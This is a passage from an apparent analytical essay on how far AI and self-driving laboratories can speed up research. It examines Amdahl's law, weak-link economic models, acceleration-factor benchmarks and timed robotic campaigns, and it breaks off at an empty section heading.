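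Output rises sixfold if the other scientists form new teams with questions of their own. The factor of six is therefore a gain in discoveries per scientist, much like the gain from running more projects in parallel, and implies little about elapsed time. It also depends on having enough good questions for all the teams. Agrawal and colleagues expect that slow stages such as experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time.

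### Models in which slow tasks hold back the rest

Economists call a task a "weak link" if doing more of the other tasks cannot make up for doing too little of it. C. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build their model of the economy from such tasks. The elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task compensates for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

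They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share $c$ of all costs, while the other tasks stayed as they are. Output would rise by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

At $\sigma = 1/2$ the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's limit. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% at this value of $\sigma$. The gain is smaller at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They put cognitive work at a third of the economy. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, output would rise by 50% at $\sigma = 1/2$ but by less than 20% at 0.3. Output would more than triple at $\sigma = 3/4$.

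So a lot depends on $\sigma$, and the evidence for 0.3 is indirect. Jones and Tonetti base it on studies of how easily capital substitutes for labor, which in their model sets an upper limit on $\sigma$. They also note that the share of income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if cheap computing made the other tasks relatively scarce. This supports a value below 1 but does little to distinguish 0.3 from 0.5 or 0.7, and a research project may not behave like the whole economy.

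As an example from research, Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He makes this argument even though he readily accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very fast, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes.

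### Weak links inside research

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the idea directly to research. A parameter $\theta$ sets the kind of average used to combine output on separate tasks into overall progress. At $\theta = 0$ it is the geometric mean, and at $\theta = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is how Amdahl's law combines speeds. If one of two equally important tasks becomes infinitely productive, progress becomes infinite under the geometric mean but only doubles under the harmonic mean.

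In an earlier study, Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated $\theta$ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field, which is decent evidence that bottlenecks in research are common and roughly as strong as in Amdahl's law. But the estimates are based on differences between the people on a team, and $\theta$ could be different for differences between machines.

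In this model, a laboratory can also move its budget to the tasks where it helps most, which raises the maximum gain. If a task accounts for 20% of costs and becomes infinitely productive, progress at $\theta = -1$ rises by a factor of $1/0.8^2 \approx 1.56$, compared with 1.25 under Amdahl's law. One factor of 1.25 comes from removing the task as a constraint, and the other from spending its old budget on the remaining tasks. The second factor applies only if more money speeds up those tasks. A laboratory can hire more people to interpret its data, but spending more doesn't make cells divide faster, and the model has no term for irreducible time.

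The table shows each model's result for a stage with a 20% share, meaning 20% of elapsed time in Amdahl's law and 20% of costs in the weak-links and geometric models. The product model does not use the share.

| Model | Main assumption | Stage 6 times better | Stage infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak links, $\sigma = 0.3$ | Nobody moves to the slow tasks | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Amdahl's law | Stages follow one another and their times add up | 1.20 | 1.25 |
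| Weak links, $\theta = -1$ | Freed money goes to the slow tasks | 1.29 | 1.56 |
| Geometric mean | Tasks partly make up for one another | 1.43 | No limit |
| Product of stages | Staffing adjusts, and new teams have questions to work on | 6 | No limit |

Amdahl's law is the right choice for the elapsed time of a single project whose stages don't overlap, because it just adds up the time each stage takes. The other rows describe different quantities, such as progress per dollar or discoveries per scientist, so a sixfold gain in discoveries per scientist is not evidence that a cure will arrive six times sooner. A government that wants more results from a fixed research budget may still care more about those quantities than about how long each project takes.

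Benjamin Jones also works out what a tenfold gain in the rate of progress would take. He starts from a field in which machines do half of the research tasks and account for a third of the costs, with $\theta = -1$. If AI takes over a quarter of the tasks that people still do, progress can become at most four times faster, however intelligent the AI is. A tenfold gain requires AI to take over at least about half of those tasks, and at that threshold the AI would have to be infinitely productive. At 60%, machines have to become about 100 times more productive, and at 80% about ten times is enough.

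The range of tasks that AI can speed up therefore matters more than how well it does a few of them. Closed loops alone are unlikely to produce a tenfold gain, since they cover only a few of the tasks in a project. Such a gain is more plausible for Amodei's "virtual biologist", which does nearly everything. Jones concludes that even the millions of geniuses in Amodei's "powerful AI" will not make progress ten times faster if more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer.

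There may also be bottlenecks between fields. A large increase in lifespan requires progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and much else, because a person saved from one disease can still die of another. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the overall result.

He notes that much smaller gains would still matter. If AI raised yearly productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, a speedup of about 1.4 times, living standards after 150 years would be around 50 times as high as today.

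### Liang's ninety percent

Liang uses Amdahl's law to explain why Amodei's forecast is 5 to 10 years rather than 5 to 10 months. In Liang's model, a task consists of many small decisions. Some are routine, meaning an AI agent can infer what its user wants, and the rest are novel, so a person has to make them. People must also check and correct the agent's work. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but if the novel fraction stays the same, total human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task.

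Liang supposes that roughly 90% of scientific labor is routine execution, such as running assays and screening compounds, and that the other 10% is a series of insights that have to come in order. The insights then limit the overall speedup to about tenfold, which would turn a century of progress into a decade.

Liang assumes the 90% and cites no measurement for it. The result is very sensitive to this figure. The limit would be five at 80% and 20 at 95%. The agreement with Amodei's number is therefore not independent support for the forecast.

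If routine work were infinitely fast, the overall speedup would be tenfold, because the remaining 10% of the work would take as long as before. Liang calls a tenfold speedup of the routine part plausible, which would give an overall speedup of $1/(0.1 + 0.9/10) \approx 5.3$, so a century of progress would take about 19 years. If routine work were six times faster, the overall speedup would be fourfold and the same progress would take 25 years. These estimates cover only mental effort, and Liang notes that laboratory work and clinical trials add more time.

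Liang and Amodei reach the same tenfold figure with nearly opposite views of what the bottleneck is. Liang expects AI to speed up routine work while insight remains slow, whereas Amodei expects AI to supply the insight.

Liang allows that an AI system thinking 100 times faster than a person could compress a year of successive insights into a few days. The 10% of the work that requires insight would then no longer take a fixed amount of time. If insight became 100 times faster and routine work ten times faster, the overall speedup would be about 11, and routine work would be the bottleneck. Liang also expects the novel fraction to shrink as AI systems learn, and makes an exception for fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the results. The ceiling of ten therefore holds only while insights come no faster than people can produce them.

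### Changing the project instead of speeding it up

Amdahl's law is arithmetic, so the good objections to it are about its inputs. The calculation holds fixed the list of stages, each stage's share of the project's time and the number of rounds, but all of these can change.

Researchers can also replace a stage or skip it, as the catalyst team did when it replaced lifetime tests with a short electrical test. A project might have one year of design, two years of laboratory tests and a two-year animal study. Making the laboratory tests six times faster would shorten it from five years to three years and four months, a speedup of 1.5. If the tests also predicted the animal results well enough to skip that study, the project would take 16 months, a speedup of 3.75. The possibility of skipping stages is a strong objection to any speedup ceiling calculated from today's stages. However, researchers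 first have to show that the substitute predicts what the old stage measured, which usually means running both for a while, so the first projects to use a substitute may save no time.

Each stage's share of project time also changes, even if nobody replaces anything. When a stage that took half of a project becomes six times faster, its share falls to 14%, and people have a much stronger reason to speed up the rest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticizes Jones and Tonetti on this point, because new ideas in their model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their innovation at the bottlenecks. It adds that AI may make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks without replacing those people. Both points seem partly right, and both mean that a model with fixed bottlenecks will be too pessimistic in the long run.

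Bottlenecks still matter, though. For a project to become ten times faster, no stage can afterward take more than a tenth of the original total time. A stage that took 30% must therefore become at least three times faster, even if every other stage takes no time. Aiming innovation at such a stage helps only if the stage can be shortened, which is by definition hardest for irreducible time.

Speeding up one stage can also add work to others. A laboratory that runs six times as many experiments produces six times as many results for someone to interpret, and perhaps more promising candidates to confirm. Benjamin Jones notes that new research tools can create new tasks for people, which limits the share of the work that machines do. If the extra interpretation takes more time than the loop saves, the whole project takes longer.

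A broader objection is that AI will speed up more than one stage. Doubling the speed of every stage shortens a project as much as making half of it instantaneous, and may well be easier. AI could also speed up the development of better AI. Coey says Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent this because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas.

The results of that model depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, income in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend in the draft of March 29, 2026, down from 19% in an earlier draft. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches almost 10% a year by 2040, and it eventually explodes unless some tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes 13% for this fast scenario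 and predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. The dispute is mostly about how soon the weak links disappear, which a speedup from one kind of laboratory can't settle.

Better choices can also reduce the number of rounds, which is probably the most promising way around the ceiling. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up a stage shortens only that stage, but removing a round removes everything in it, including the waiting, the paperwork and the writing up. In the chain of 20 two-year rounds, sixfold faster experiments gave about 23 years. If better choices also halved the number of rounds, the chain would take less than 12 years. If the other work in each round also became twice as fast, the chain would take under seven years, an overall speedup of six with no single improvement greater than sixfold.

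An acceleration factor measures the reduction in experiments within one campaign. The rounds in the chain are whole projects, and what someone learns in one often changes the question for the next. An algorithm that finds the best recipe in ten experiments instead of 60 may not reduce the number of projects. If each round were cut to 14 months, only three of the 20 rounds would fit into four years, a tenth of the chain's original 40.

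## Controlled benchmarks of closed-loop experiment selection

The median factor of six in these calculations comes from Adesiji and colleagues, who collected studies that applied an algorithm and a reference method to the same problem. They searched a publication database for "self-driving lab" and found 111 studies, of which only about 40% directly benchmarked performance. The final collection has 42 studies with 63 benchmarks. The review lists 33 acceleration factors between 1.3 and 100, drawn from 23 studies.

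None of the 33 factors is below 1. An algorithm should sometimes lose to random search in a single campaign by chance, but a team whose algorithm lost has little reason to publish the comparison. The typical factor is therefore probably somewhat lower than 6, but nobody knows by how much.

The review summarizes its finding as "six times faster than random sampling", but only 19 of the 33 factors use random search as the baseline. The medians of the listed factors differ considerably by baseline.

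| Baseline | Number of factors | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 19 | 5 |
| Experiments spread evenly over the possibilities | 6 | 35 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 |
| A person | 2 | 1.3 |

Grid search, which spaces experiments evenly, looks like a very poor baseline partly because of how researchers count its experiments. They fix the number beforehand and usually count all of them, even if the best result came early, whereas a random search can stop as soon as it reaches the target.

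One of these six factors is a poor measure of speedup. In a search for brighter quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals, researchers ran 150 evenly spread experiments and gave the results to an algorithm, which found a better result within four more experiments. The listed factor of 37.5 is 150 divided by 4. But the algorithm used the data from the first 150, so the whole search took 154 experiments and saved none.

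### Real experiments, replays and simulations

The benchmarks also differ in where their data come from. In a physical benchmark, a laboratory runs at least two separate campaigns, one with the algorithm and one with the reference method. In a replay, the algorithm chooses from a table of completed experiments and receives the stored result. In a simulation, a computer model supplies the results.

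The median factor is 18 for the seven physical benchmarks, 5 for the 19 replays and 7.4 for the seven simulations. The higher physical median does not show that algorithms do better in real laboratories, because four of the seven physical factors have evenly spread experiments as their baseline. A fifth, the factor of 20 for the catalyst algorithm of Fatehi and colleagues, belongs with the replays because it comes from an existing dataset. Of the remaining two, only one is measured against random search, a tenfold saving in a search for gold nanoparticles with particular optical properties.

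In a replay, the algorithm can choose only experiments that are in the table, and repeating one returns the same number, so repeats don't show how noisy the measurement is. But a computer can replay a campaign hundreds of times from different starting points, which averages out luck, while physical benchmarks often compare just a few campaigns. Replays are probably the better evidence on the narrow question of how many experiments an algorithm saves over random choice, and their median is close to the overall median.

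### Eighteen or fifty-six: the crossed barrels

The most thorough physical benchmark used plastic structures that absorb energy when crushed, like a car's crumple zone. Gongora, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*, searched a family of "crossed barrels", in which twisted hollow columns hold two round platforms apart. The four variables were the columns' number, radius, thickness and twist angle. Five 3D printers made the structures, and a robot arm carried them to a machine that crushed them and recorded how much energy they absorbed.

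For the baseline, the system tested a grid of 600 designs, three copies of each, for a total of 1,800 tests. It then ran six closed-loop campaigns of 100 tests each. To check the results, the team printed ten copies of the best design from each campaign and ten of the best design predicted from the grid data. Five of the six campaigns had found a tougher design than the grid had, including all three that used expected improvement to choose their tests. The factor of 18 is the 1,800 grid tests divided by the 100 tests in a campaign.

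The larger factor comes from a separate campaign that used several printers in parallel. After 12 hours and 32 tests, it had matched the toughness of the grid's best design, which gives a factor of about 56 (1,800 / 32). By the next check, after 64 tests, it had beaten that design, which would give a factor of about 28.

The speedup also depends on whether the three copies of each design in the grid are counted separately. Counting designs instead of tests gives a factor of 6 (600 divided by 100) or about 19 (600 divided by 32). Repeating tests was reasonable, since the toughness of 240 copies of a single design had a standard deviation of almost 13% of the mean. According to Adesiji and colleagues, another group later replayed the grid data against random search and got factors of 2, 4 and 8 with three versions of the algorithm. The published factors for this one family of plastic structures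 range from 2 to 56.

Benchmarks this careful are rare because they require so many experiments. Gongora and colleagues note that they ran more than 2,500 experiments to show that 32 were enough.

### A factor of 100 without a physical baseline

The highest factor in the collection comes from Ada, a self-driving laboratory in Vancouver that makes thin palladium films. In *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*, MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2022) wanted films that conduct electricity well and form at temperatures low enough to coat plastics without damaging them. These goals conflict, so Ada searched for the whole curve of best trade-offs between them. It varied the mix of two fuels, the ratio of fuel to oxidizer, the solution's concentration and the temperature.

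Ada ran the search four times, with 253 physical experiments in total, and found recipes that produce conductive films at about 190 °C, whereas the earlier method had needed 250 °C. But Ada never ran a random search for comparison.

The factor of 100 comes from a simulation. MacLeod and colleagues fitted a smooth statistical surface to the results of all four campaigns, treated it as the truth, and ran both methods on it 1,000 times. Without measurement noise, the algorithm did better with fewer than 100 samples than random search did with 10,000. With realistic noise, the algorithm still beat random search, but by a smaller margin.

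The simulation also favors the algorithm because the simulated surface is a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that the algorithm uses. The algorithm's assumption of smoothness is therefore true by construction, while real chemistry can have sudden jumps.

Running 10,000 random experiments at Ada's usual two samples an hour would take about seven months of continuous work. No laboratory would do this, so the factor of 100 doesn't measure time that Ada saved.

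The second-highest factor, 61, also comes from a model fitted to data, in this case on making solar cells. The same researchers ran a smaller physical comparison, in which the algorithm found four times as many high-performing films as evenly spread experiments did within 85 process conditions. This result is much less dramatic, though it is a different measure from the acceleration factor.

### Why the factor depends on the target

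For random search, the number of experiments is easy to calculate. If a fraction $q$ of all recipes meets the target, the chance that $n$ random picks all miss is $(1-q)^n$. The search has an even chance of success when this equals one half, which for small $q$ happens at

$$n \approx \frac{0.69}{q}$$

Random search therefore needs about seven experiments to find a recipe in the best 10%, 69 for the best 1%, and 693 for the best 0.1%. If an algorithm needs 7, 15 and 30 experiments for the same targets, its acceleration factor is 1, 4.6 or 23, depending on which target the researchers report. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the factor rose steadily until the algorithm found the best recipe.

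The difference in quality, by contrast, shrinks late in a campaign. Researchers measure it with the enhancement factor, which is the algorithm's best result divided by the reference method's best result after the same number of experiments. In the published campaigns, this factor peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declines. By then the algorithm has found something close to the best recipe and can improve little, while random search keeps catching up. In the catalyst search with 256 possible recipes, for example, every method would find the same best recipe after trying all 256.

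Enhancement factors based on the measured property are mostly between 1 and 2, and the figure for the crossed barrels is about 1.2. An algorithm that needs 18 times fewer tests than a grid may therefore give a structure only 20% tougher when both methods have the same number of tests. The reduction in tests matters more if the laboratory would otherwise have kept testing until it reached a demanding target, while the improvement in the product matters more if it would have stopped when the money ran out.

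The number of variables matters for a similar reason. Suppose a good recipe needs every variable in the right fifth of its range. With two variables, 4% of recipes qualify, and random search needs about 17 experiments for a 50% chance of finding one. With four variables, only 0.16% qualify, and it needs about 433. An algorithm can use each result to learn something about all the variables, so the number of experiments it needs usually grows more slowly.

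Adesiji and colleagues report that the acceleration factor tends to rise with the number of variables, which they call a "blessing of dimensionality". The factors they list support a weaker version of this claim, with a median of 2.5 for problems with up to three variables, 10 for those with four, and 7.4 for those with five or more. Factors for four-variable problems alone range from 1.4 to 100. The baseline and the target seem to matter at least as much as the number of variables.

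### Scientists as the baseline

Random search is a convenient baseline because it takes almost no effort to simulate and doesn't depend on anyone's skill, but chemists don't choose experiments at random. According to *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future*, a chemist uses similar reactions, an understanding of the mechanism and intuition to choose a starting point, and then most commonly changes one variable at a time.

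This approach uses knowledge that a random search lacks, but it can miss good combinations of conditions. Suppose heat lowers the yield in one solvent and raises it in another. A chemist who settles on a low temperature while using the first solvent may then test the second only at that temperature, get a poor yield, and never learn that it works very well hot.

*Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) provides the best comparison between Bayesian optimization and people. The team ran all 1,728 combinations of conditions for a step in making a drug candidate in the laboratory, then built an online game that showed players the measured yield for each combination they chose. Fifty expert chemists and engineers from universities and industry played the game, and the team ran Bayesian optimization on it 50 times.

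In the first five experiments, the experts' yields were about 15% higher than the optimizer's. The optimizer started with random picks, while the experts knew which conditions usually work. By the 15th experiment, the optimizer's average had overtaken theirs. Within 50 experiments, it found the best conditions, which none of the experts found.

The acceleration factor in this result depends on the target yield. It is below 1 for a modest yield that an expert reaches in the first few tries, and above 1 for a high yield. It can't be calculated for the very best conditions because the experts never found them. The optimizer may therefore be very useful to a manufacturer who will run the reaction for years but of no use to a chemist who needs only a workable reaction.

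The final gap was also small for many players. According to the submitted manuscript, as quoted in the paper's *Peer Review File* (2021), around half of them came within 1% of the best yield. One referee objected that the team had not repeated the measurements, and so had not shown that yields of 99% and 100% were really different. The referee also complained that the search space was small and that the researchers had used their own expertise to narrow it. This last point applies to most benchmarks, since the people who choose the ranges do part of the work for both competitors.

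Nakayama, Shimizu and colleagues (2022) ran a much simpler test in *Tuning of Bayesian optimization for materials synthesis*, using a mathematical function to imitate how the result of a synthesis depends on temperature. Adesiji and colleagues report that human experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature and Bayesian optimization needed ten, which gives the factor of 1.3. The optimizer needed suitable settings to do this, and the purpose of the study was to find them. People can picture the whole curve when there is only one variable, so 1.3 is probably near the low end of an algorithm's advantage over them.

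People don't always beat random search, though. *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence* describes Clio, a robotic system that found fast-charging battery electrolytes six times faster than random search. Adesiji and colleagues list this result as a replay, and for the same problem they list a factor of 1.3 for random search against a person. If that entry names the tested method first, as the others do, random search beat the person. The algorithm would then be about eight times faster than the person, assuming both comparisons used the same target.

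People can also miss good reaction conditions for a long time. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* describes an optimizer that searched for conditions that work for many different starting materials. It roughly doubled the average yield that experts had reached after years of work on the same problem. This is a gain in quality, and nobody knows how many more experiments the experts would have needed to match it.

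Judging by the comparisons with people, the speedup over a good scientist is probably well below 6 for problems with few variables and a moderate target, but it could be higher than 6 for large search spaces with unexpected combinations. There are too few human benchmarks to say which kind of problem is more typical of research.

### Do newer AI systems raise the factor?

Most of these benchmarks use Bayesian optimization or a similar method, and current AI models may choose experiments better. Qin and colleagues tested this directly in a dye-mixing comparison from November 2026, in which the Claude agent beat Bayesian optimization on all three targets.

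The agent's lead of 11 mixtures on each of the first two targets may come mostly from a better start. It began every campaign by testing equal parts of all four liquids and then each liquid alone, as a sensible person might, while the Bayesian campaigns began with 12 random mixtures. A Bayesian optimizer that started with the agent's five mixtures might have eliminated much of the lead.

A slow start doesn't explain the result for the third target as easily, because the Bayesian optimizer had 36 further tries and settled in a narrow region without matching the color. The agent fitted several kinds of curve to the data and changed its approach when one didn't work. It had Bayesian optimization software available but never used it. With one campaign per method and target, the difference could still be partly luck, and Qin and colleagues say more experiments may be needed.

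The test also withheld subject knowledge, which may be a language model's main advantage. The instructions called the liquids and measurements only $x$ and $y$, so the agent had no indication that it was mixing colors and couldn't use information about dyes from its training. In the chemistry game, this kind of knowledge put the experts ahead in the first five experiments. An agent that started like an expert and kept searching like an optimizer could plausibly beat both, but the dye experiment didn't test this.

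### From a benchmark to a forecast

A forecast of faster science needs a comparison with what scientists would otherwise have done. Adesiji and colleagues note that acceleration factors can be multiplied when they refer to the same target, and they can be divided in the same way. If an algorithm needs a sixth as many experiments as random search, and a scientist needs a third as many, the algorithm's acceleration factor over the scientist is 2. For a project that spends half its time on experiments, Amdahl's law then gives an overall speedup of 1.3, compared with 1.7 if the factor of 6 over random search were used.

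The "third" in this example is made up, because hardly anyone has measured how much better scientists are than random search. A forecaster who uses 6 assumes they are no better, and one who uses 1.3 relies on a test with a single variable. It seems more honest to use a range, perhaps from 1 to 10, and check whether the forecast still holds at the low end.

The right baseline also depends on when the forecast starts. A laboratory that uses Bayesian optimization already has the gain over random search. Newer AI could add a gain closer to the agent's factor of 1.5 to 2 on the first two dye targets, if that result holds up on real problems.

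None of these factors compares elapsed time. The fast crossed-barrel campaign ran 32 tests in 12 hours, and at that rate the grid's 1,800 tests would take four weeks. But the researchers knew all 600 grid designs from the start, so with 56 times as many printers they could have finished the grid in 12 hours too. The closed loop certainly reduced the printing and plastic needed, but it saved time only because there were too few printers to run the whole grid in parallel.

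The count also usually leaves out preparatory experiments like those for the catalyst search. One set of these experiments can serve many campaigns, but in the first campaign they may outnumber the experiments saved.

Faster decisions wouldn't have sped up the dye experiments much either. The agent took 19 seconds on average to choose a mixture and the Bayesian optimizer took 16, while the robot needed about four and a half minutes to make and measure each one. An instant decision would have shortened each cycle by only about 7%.

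## Timed campaigns: how long the whole loop takes

The time saved by running fewer experiments depends on how long each one takes and how much waiting surrounds it. Measuring that saving requires timing every step of both the old way of working and the new one. In *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2023) did this for a catalyst search that runs entirely on computers. Software did some of the steps up to 1,000 times faster than a person, but the whole search became only about ten times faster.

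### A time ledger for a catalyst search

The candidates were single-atom alloys, in which scattered atoms of one metal sit in the surface of another. How strongly a small molecule sticks to the surface helps predict how well the alloy works as a catalyst. Researchers calculate this with density functional theory, which simulates the electrons in a material and can occupy a computer cluster for days. For each simulation, someone also has to do the routine work of building a model of the surface, finding the places where the molecule could attach, positioning it there, writing the input files and collecting the results.

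Kavalsky and colleagues timed a researcher and then software doing these tasks for one alloy, copper with nickel atoms. Finding the attachment sites took ten minutes by hand and one second with software, a ratio of 600, which is rounded up to about 1,000 in the ledger. The total time for all six manual tasks fell from 49 minutes to 15 seconds.

The simulations sped up much less. Each one starts from a guess at the molecule's position and moves the atoms step by step until they settle. A better guess, based on the sizes of the atoms, roughly halved the number of steps. This and better settings cut the run from 46 hours to 20. For the bare surface, which has no molecule to position, the time fell only from 21 hours to 18.5.

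The remaining saving came from less waiting. If a simulation stops at two in the morning, software can restart it immediately instead of waiting for a researcher to wake up. The team simulated a million jobs finishing at random times and estimated a typical delay of nine hours. In the ledger, a hand-managed simulation that runs for 46 hours takes 72 in total, so waiting adds 26 hours, presumably from about three such delays.

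For one alloy with the molecule in one position, the times add up as follows.

| Step | By hand | Automated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six manual tasks | 49 min | 15 s | about 200 |
| Simulating the bare surface | 21 h | 18.5 h | 1.1 |
| Simulating the surface with the molecule | 46 h | 20 h | 2.3 |
| Waiting for the researcher | 26 h | 0 | |
| Total | 93.8 h | 38.5 h | 2.4 |

Automating only the manual tasks would have cut the total from 93.8 hours to 93.0, a speedup of 1.01. Amdahl's law caps the speedup at about this level because these tasks took less than 1% of the time. Better starting guesses and settings bring the total down to 64.5 hours, and removing the waits brings it to 38.5. The manual tasks had large speedups individually, but they account for only about 50 minutes of the 55 hours saved.

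A real search simulates the molecule in around 200 positions per alloy but the bare surface only once, so the ratio approaches 72/20, or 3.6. The last gain comes from choosing candidates well. In a replay on about 300 known catalysts, an algorithm was three times faster than random search at finding all of the roughly 30 that met the target. Multiplying 3.6 by 3 gives 10.8, which Kavalsky and colleagues report as about 10.

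The tenfold figure is part measurement and part estimate. Kavalsky and colleagues timed the simulations and a single researcher doing the manual tasks. They modeled the waiting time, and they used random search in place of a scientist's choices because, they acknowledge, nobody has a model of how scientists traditionally search. If a chemist needs half as many candidates as random search, the overall speedup falls to 5.4.

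The simulation baseline is also rather weak. The "naive" starting guess put the molecule at the same height and angle for every metal, and a careful researcher could use the better guess without any automation. In that case, the speedup per simulation is at most 46/20, or 2.3. With the chemist's better choices as well, the whole search is about 3.5 times faster instead of 10.

The estimate rises to 15–20 if a machine-learning model replaces most of the simulations. On the same catalyst data, a model trained on about a quarter of the candidates predicted the rest to within the usual gap between such simulations and experiment. That is a fourfold saving in simulations, but the estimate is well below 10 × 4 = 40, which makes sense because the model and the search algorithm avoid many of the same simulations. Replacing the search algorithm's threefold saving with this fourfold one gives 3.6 ×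 4 = 14.4, close to the low end of the range.

These hours also differ from calendar time, because a cluster runs many simulations at once. For one alloy, 200 simulations of 72 hours each would take 600 days if run one after another. The ratio holds for calendar time only if both methods run the same number of simulations in parallel. After the search, somebody still has to make and test the alloy.

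The thousandfold speedups do matter for staff time. The design space has about 900 alloys, and 49 minutes of manual work on each would take one person 18 working weeks. Software can do the same work in under four hours, freeing the researcher for other tasks.

### Robots timed against estimates

Laboratory campaigns are harder to time because few teams repeat by hand what a robot has already done. In Burger, Maffettone and Gusev's *A mobile robotic chemist*, a robot arm on wheels looked for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It carried vials between ordinary laboratory instruments and ran 688 experiments in eight days, with an algorithm choosing each batch from the earlier results. It worked for 172 of the 192 hours, according to University of Liverpool's *Experiment too big?*

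Hebenstreit and colleagues convert the measured eight days into a speedup of about 40 by assuming that each experiment would take half a day by hand. The speedup is proportional to that assumed time. The robot averaged one experiment every 15 minutes only because the workflow handled 16 samples in parallel, at an average of one batch every four hours. A chemist with the same racks and instruments could also process samples in batches.

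| Assumed manual pace | Working days for 688 experiments | Speedup over eight days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 a day | 344 | 43 |
| 8 a day | 86 | 11 |
| 16 a day (one batch) | 43 | 5.4 |
| 32 a day (two batches) | 21.5 | 2.7 |

A chemist probably wouldn't run 688 experiments. Nessa Carson, an industrial chemist, told Chemistry World that this number would have deterred even the most diligent colleagues. A person would try fewer mixtures, chosen with more chemical knowledge, and might settle for a worse one. The robot's best mixtures produced hydrogen six times faster than its initial ones. The useful comparison would be with the time a chemist needs to match that improvement, which nobody has measured.

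*Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) is more informative because it reports how long a protein-engineering campaign took, including all delays. The goal was an enzyme that survives higher temperatures. The system searched among 1,352 possible enzymes, whose genes the robots could assemble from 34 ready-made pieces of DNA. In each round, it built the genes for three enzymes, produced the proteins, heated them and measured how much activity remained. Four copies of the algorithm each ran 20 rounds, and all four found enzymes at least 12 °C more stable than the natural ones they started from.

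One round takes nine hours on the team's own equipment, or ten hours spread over two days at the commercial cloud laboratory that ran the campaign. Twenty rounds of ten hours come to a little over eight days, so Rapp and colleagues estimate one to two weeks for continuous operation. The campaign actually took just under six months. A shipping delay stopped it for two and a half months, and system downtime, robot malfunctions and restocking took up much of the rest. About 9% of the experiments failed, presumably because of liquid-handling errors.

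Rapp and colleagues estimate that people would need 6 to 12 months for similar work, so the measured campaign was one to two times as fast. They think the cloud laboratory could finish in two months with better planning, which would be three to six times as fast. This seems realistic, since 20 rounds of two days each take 40 days. Hebenstreit and colleagues also list a best-case speedup of about 15 to 50 times, which compares the human estimate with continuous operation, without delays. But the human estimate presumably includes delays such as late deliveries and broken equipment, so the robot's time should too.

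Luck also affects how long a timed campaign takes. One copy of the algorithm found heat-tolerant enzymes by round 7, while another needed 17 rounds, although both started from the same six enzymes and followed the same rules. Rapp and colleagues trace the difference to noise in the first measurements, which led the copies to make different choices. If two teams had used this method and each run only one copy, one could have reported a search more than twice as long as the other's.

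The Toronto search for a catalyst to turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics, took five weeks, against an estimated 60 for a conventional laboratory. According to *The convergent laboratory*, robots made the metal powders and a test rig measured 30 catalysts side by side in two hours. If each test takes two hours, a laboratory with a single test cell would need 60 hours to test all 30. The twelvefold ratio therefore depends on how many test cells the conventional laboratory is assumed to have. It also combines the effects of the robots, the rig, the algorithm and the scientists' edits to the model, and these can't be separated without a ledger like Kavalsky's.

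### Ten times the data in a flow reactor

The 2025 study *Flow-Driven Data Intensification to Accelerate Autonomous Inorganic Materials Discovery* uses a different baseline, an older kind of self-driving laboratory. In a flow reactor, chemicals react as they move through a narrow tube. Researchers usually set the conditions, wait until the output settles and record one result, which can take up to an hour. The new system keeps changing the conditions and measures the flowing mixture as often as every half second. NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reports that this produces at least ten times more data in the same time.

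The gain in speed is smaller. AIChE's *Speeding Up "Self-Driving" Labs* (2025) reports that the design explores new materials at least three times as quickly as older versions. *Intelligent Flow Chemistry* (2025), a thesis by Alsaiari, one of the study's lead authors, helps explain the difference. Assuming one measurement every ten seconds, Alsaiari calculates that 15 continuous runs yield at least 720 data points in the time that 15 ordinary runs yield 15, or 48 times as many. But each continuous run varies only the reaction time, which is how long the mixture spends in the reactor. The other five variables, including temperature and concentration, still take only 15 combinations of values. The 48 points in a run therefore provide a lot of information about reaction time, but not much more than a single point would about the other variables.

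The extra data seemed to help the search. The system had to make quantum dots that glow in a chosen color, and it tried four colors with ten ordinary runs for each. It hit the right color on the first run every time. For three of the four, it also found its purest version by the fifth run. Alsaiari reports that the whole cycle, from first samples to continuous production, can fit into a day.

The continuous runs reproduced ordinary ones well, and the gain in data per hour is impressive for a laboratory that already exists. But it isn't a speedup over chemists, because the study doesn't report how long the task takes manually. To estimate that speedup, a forecaster needs a separate comparison between chemists and the older self-driving laboratory on the same task.

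### When speedups multiply

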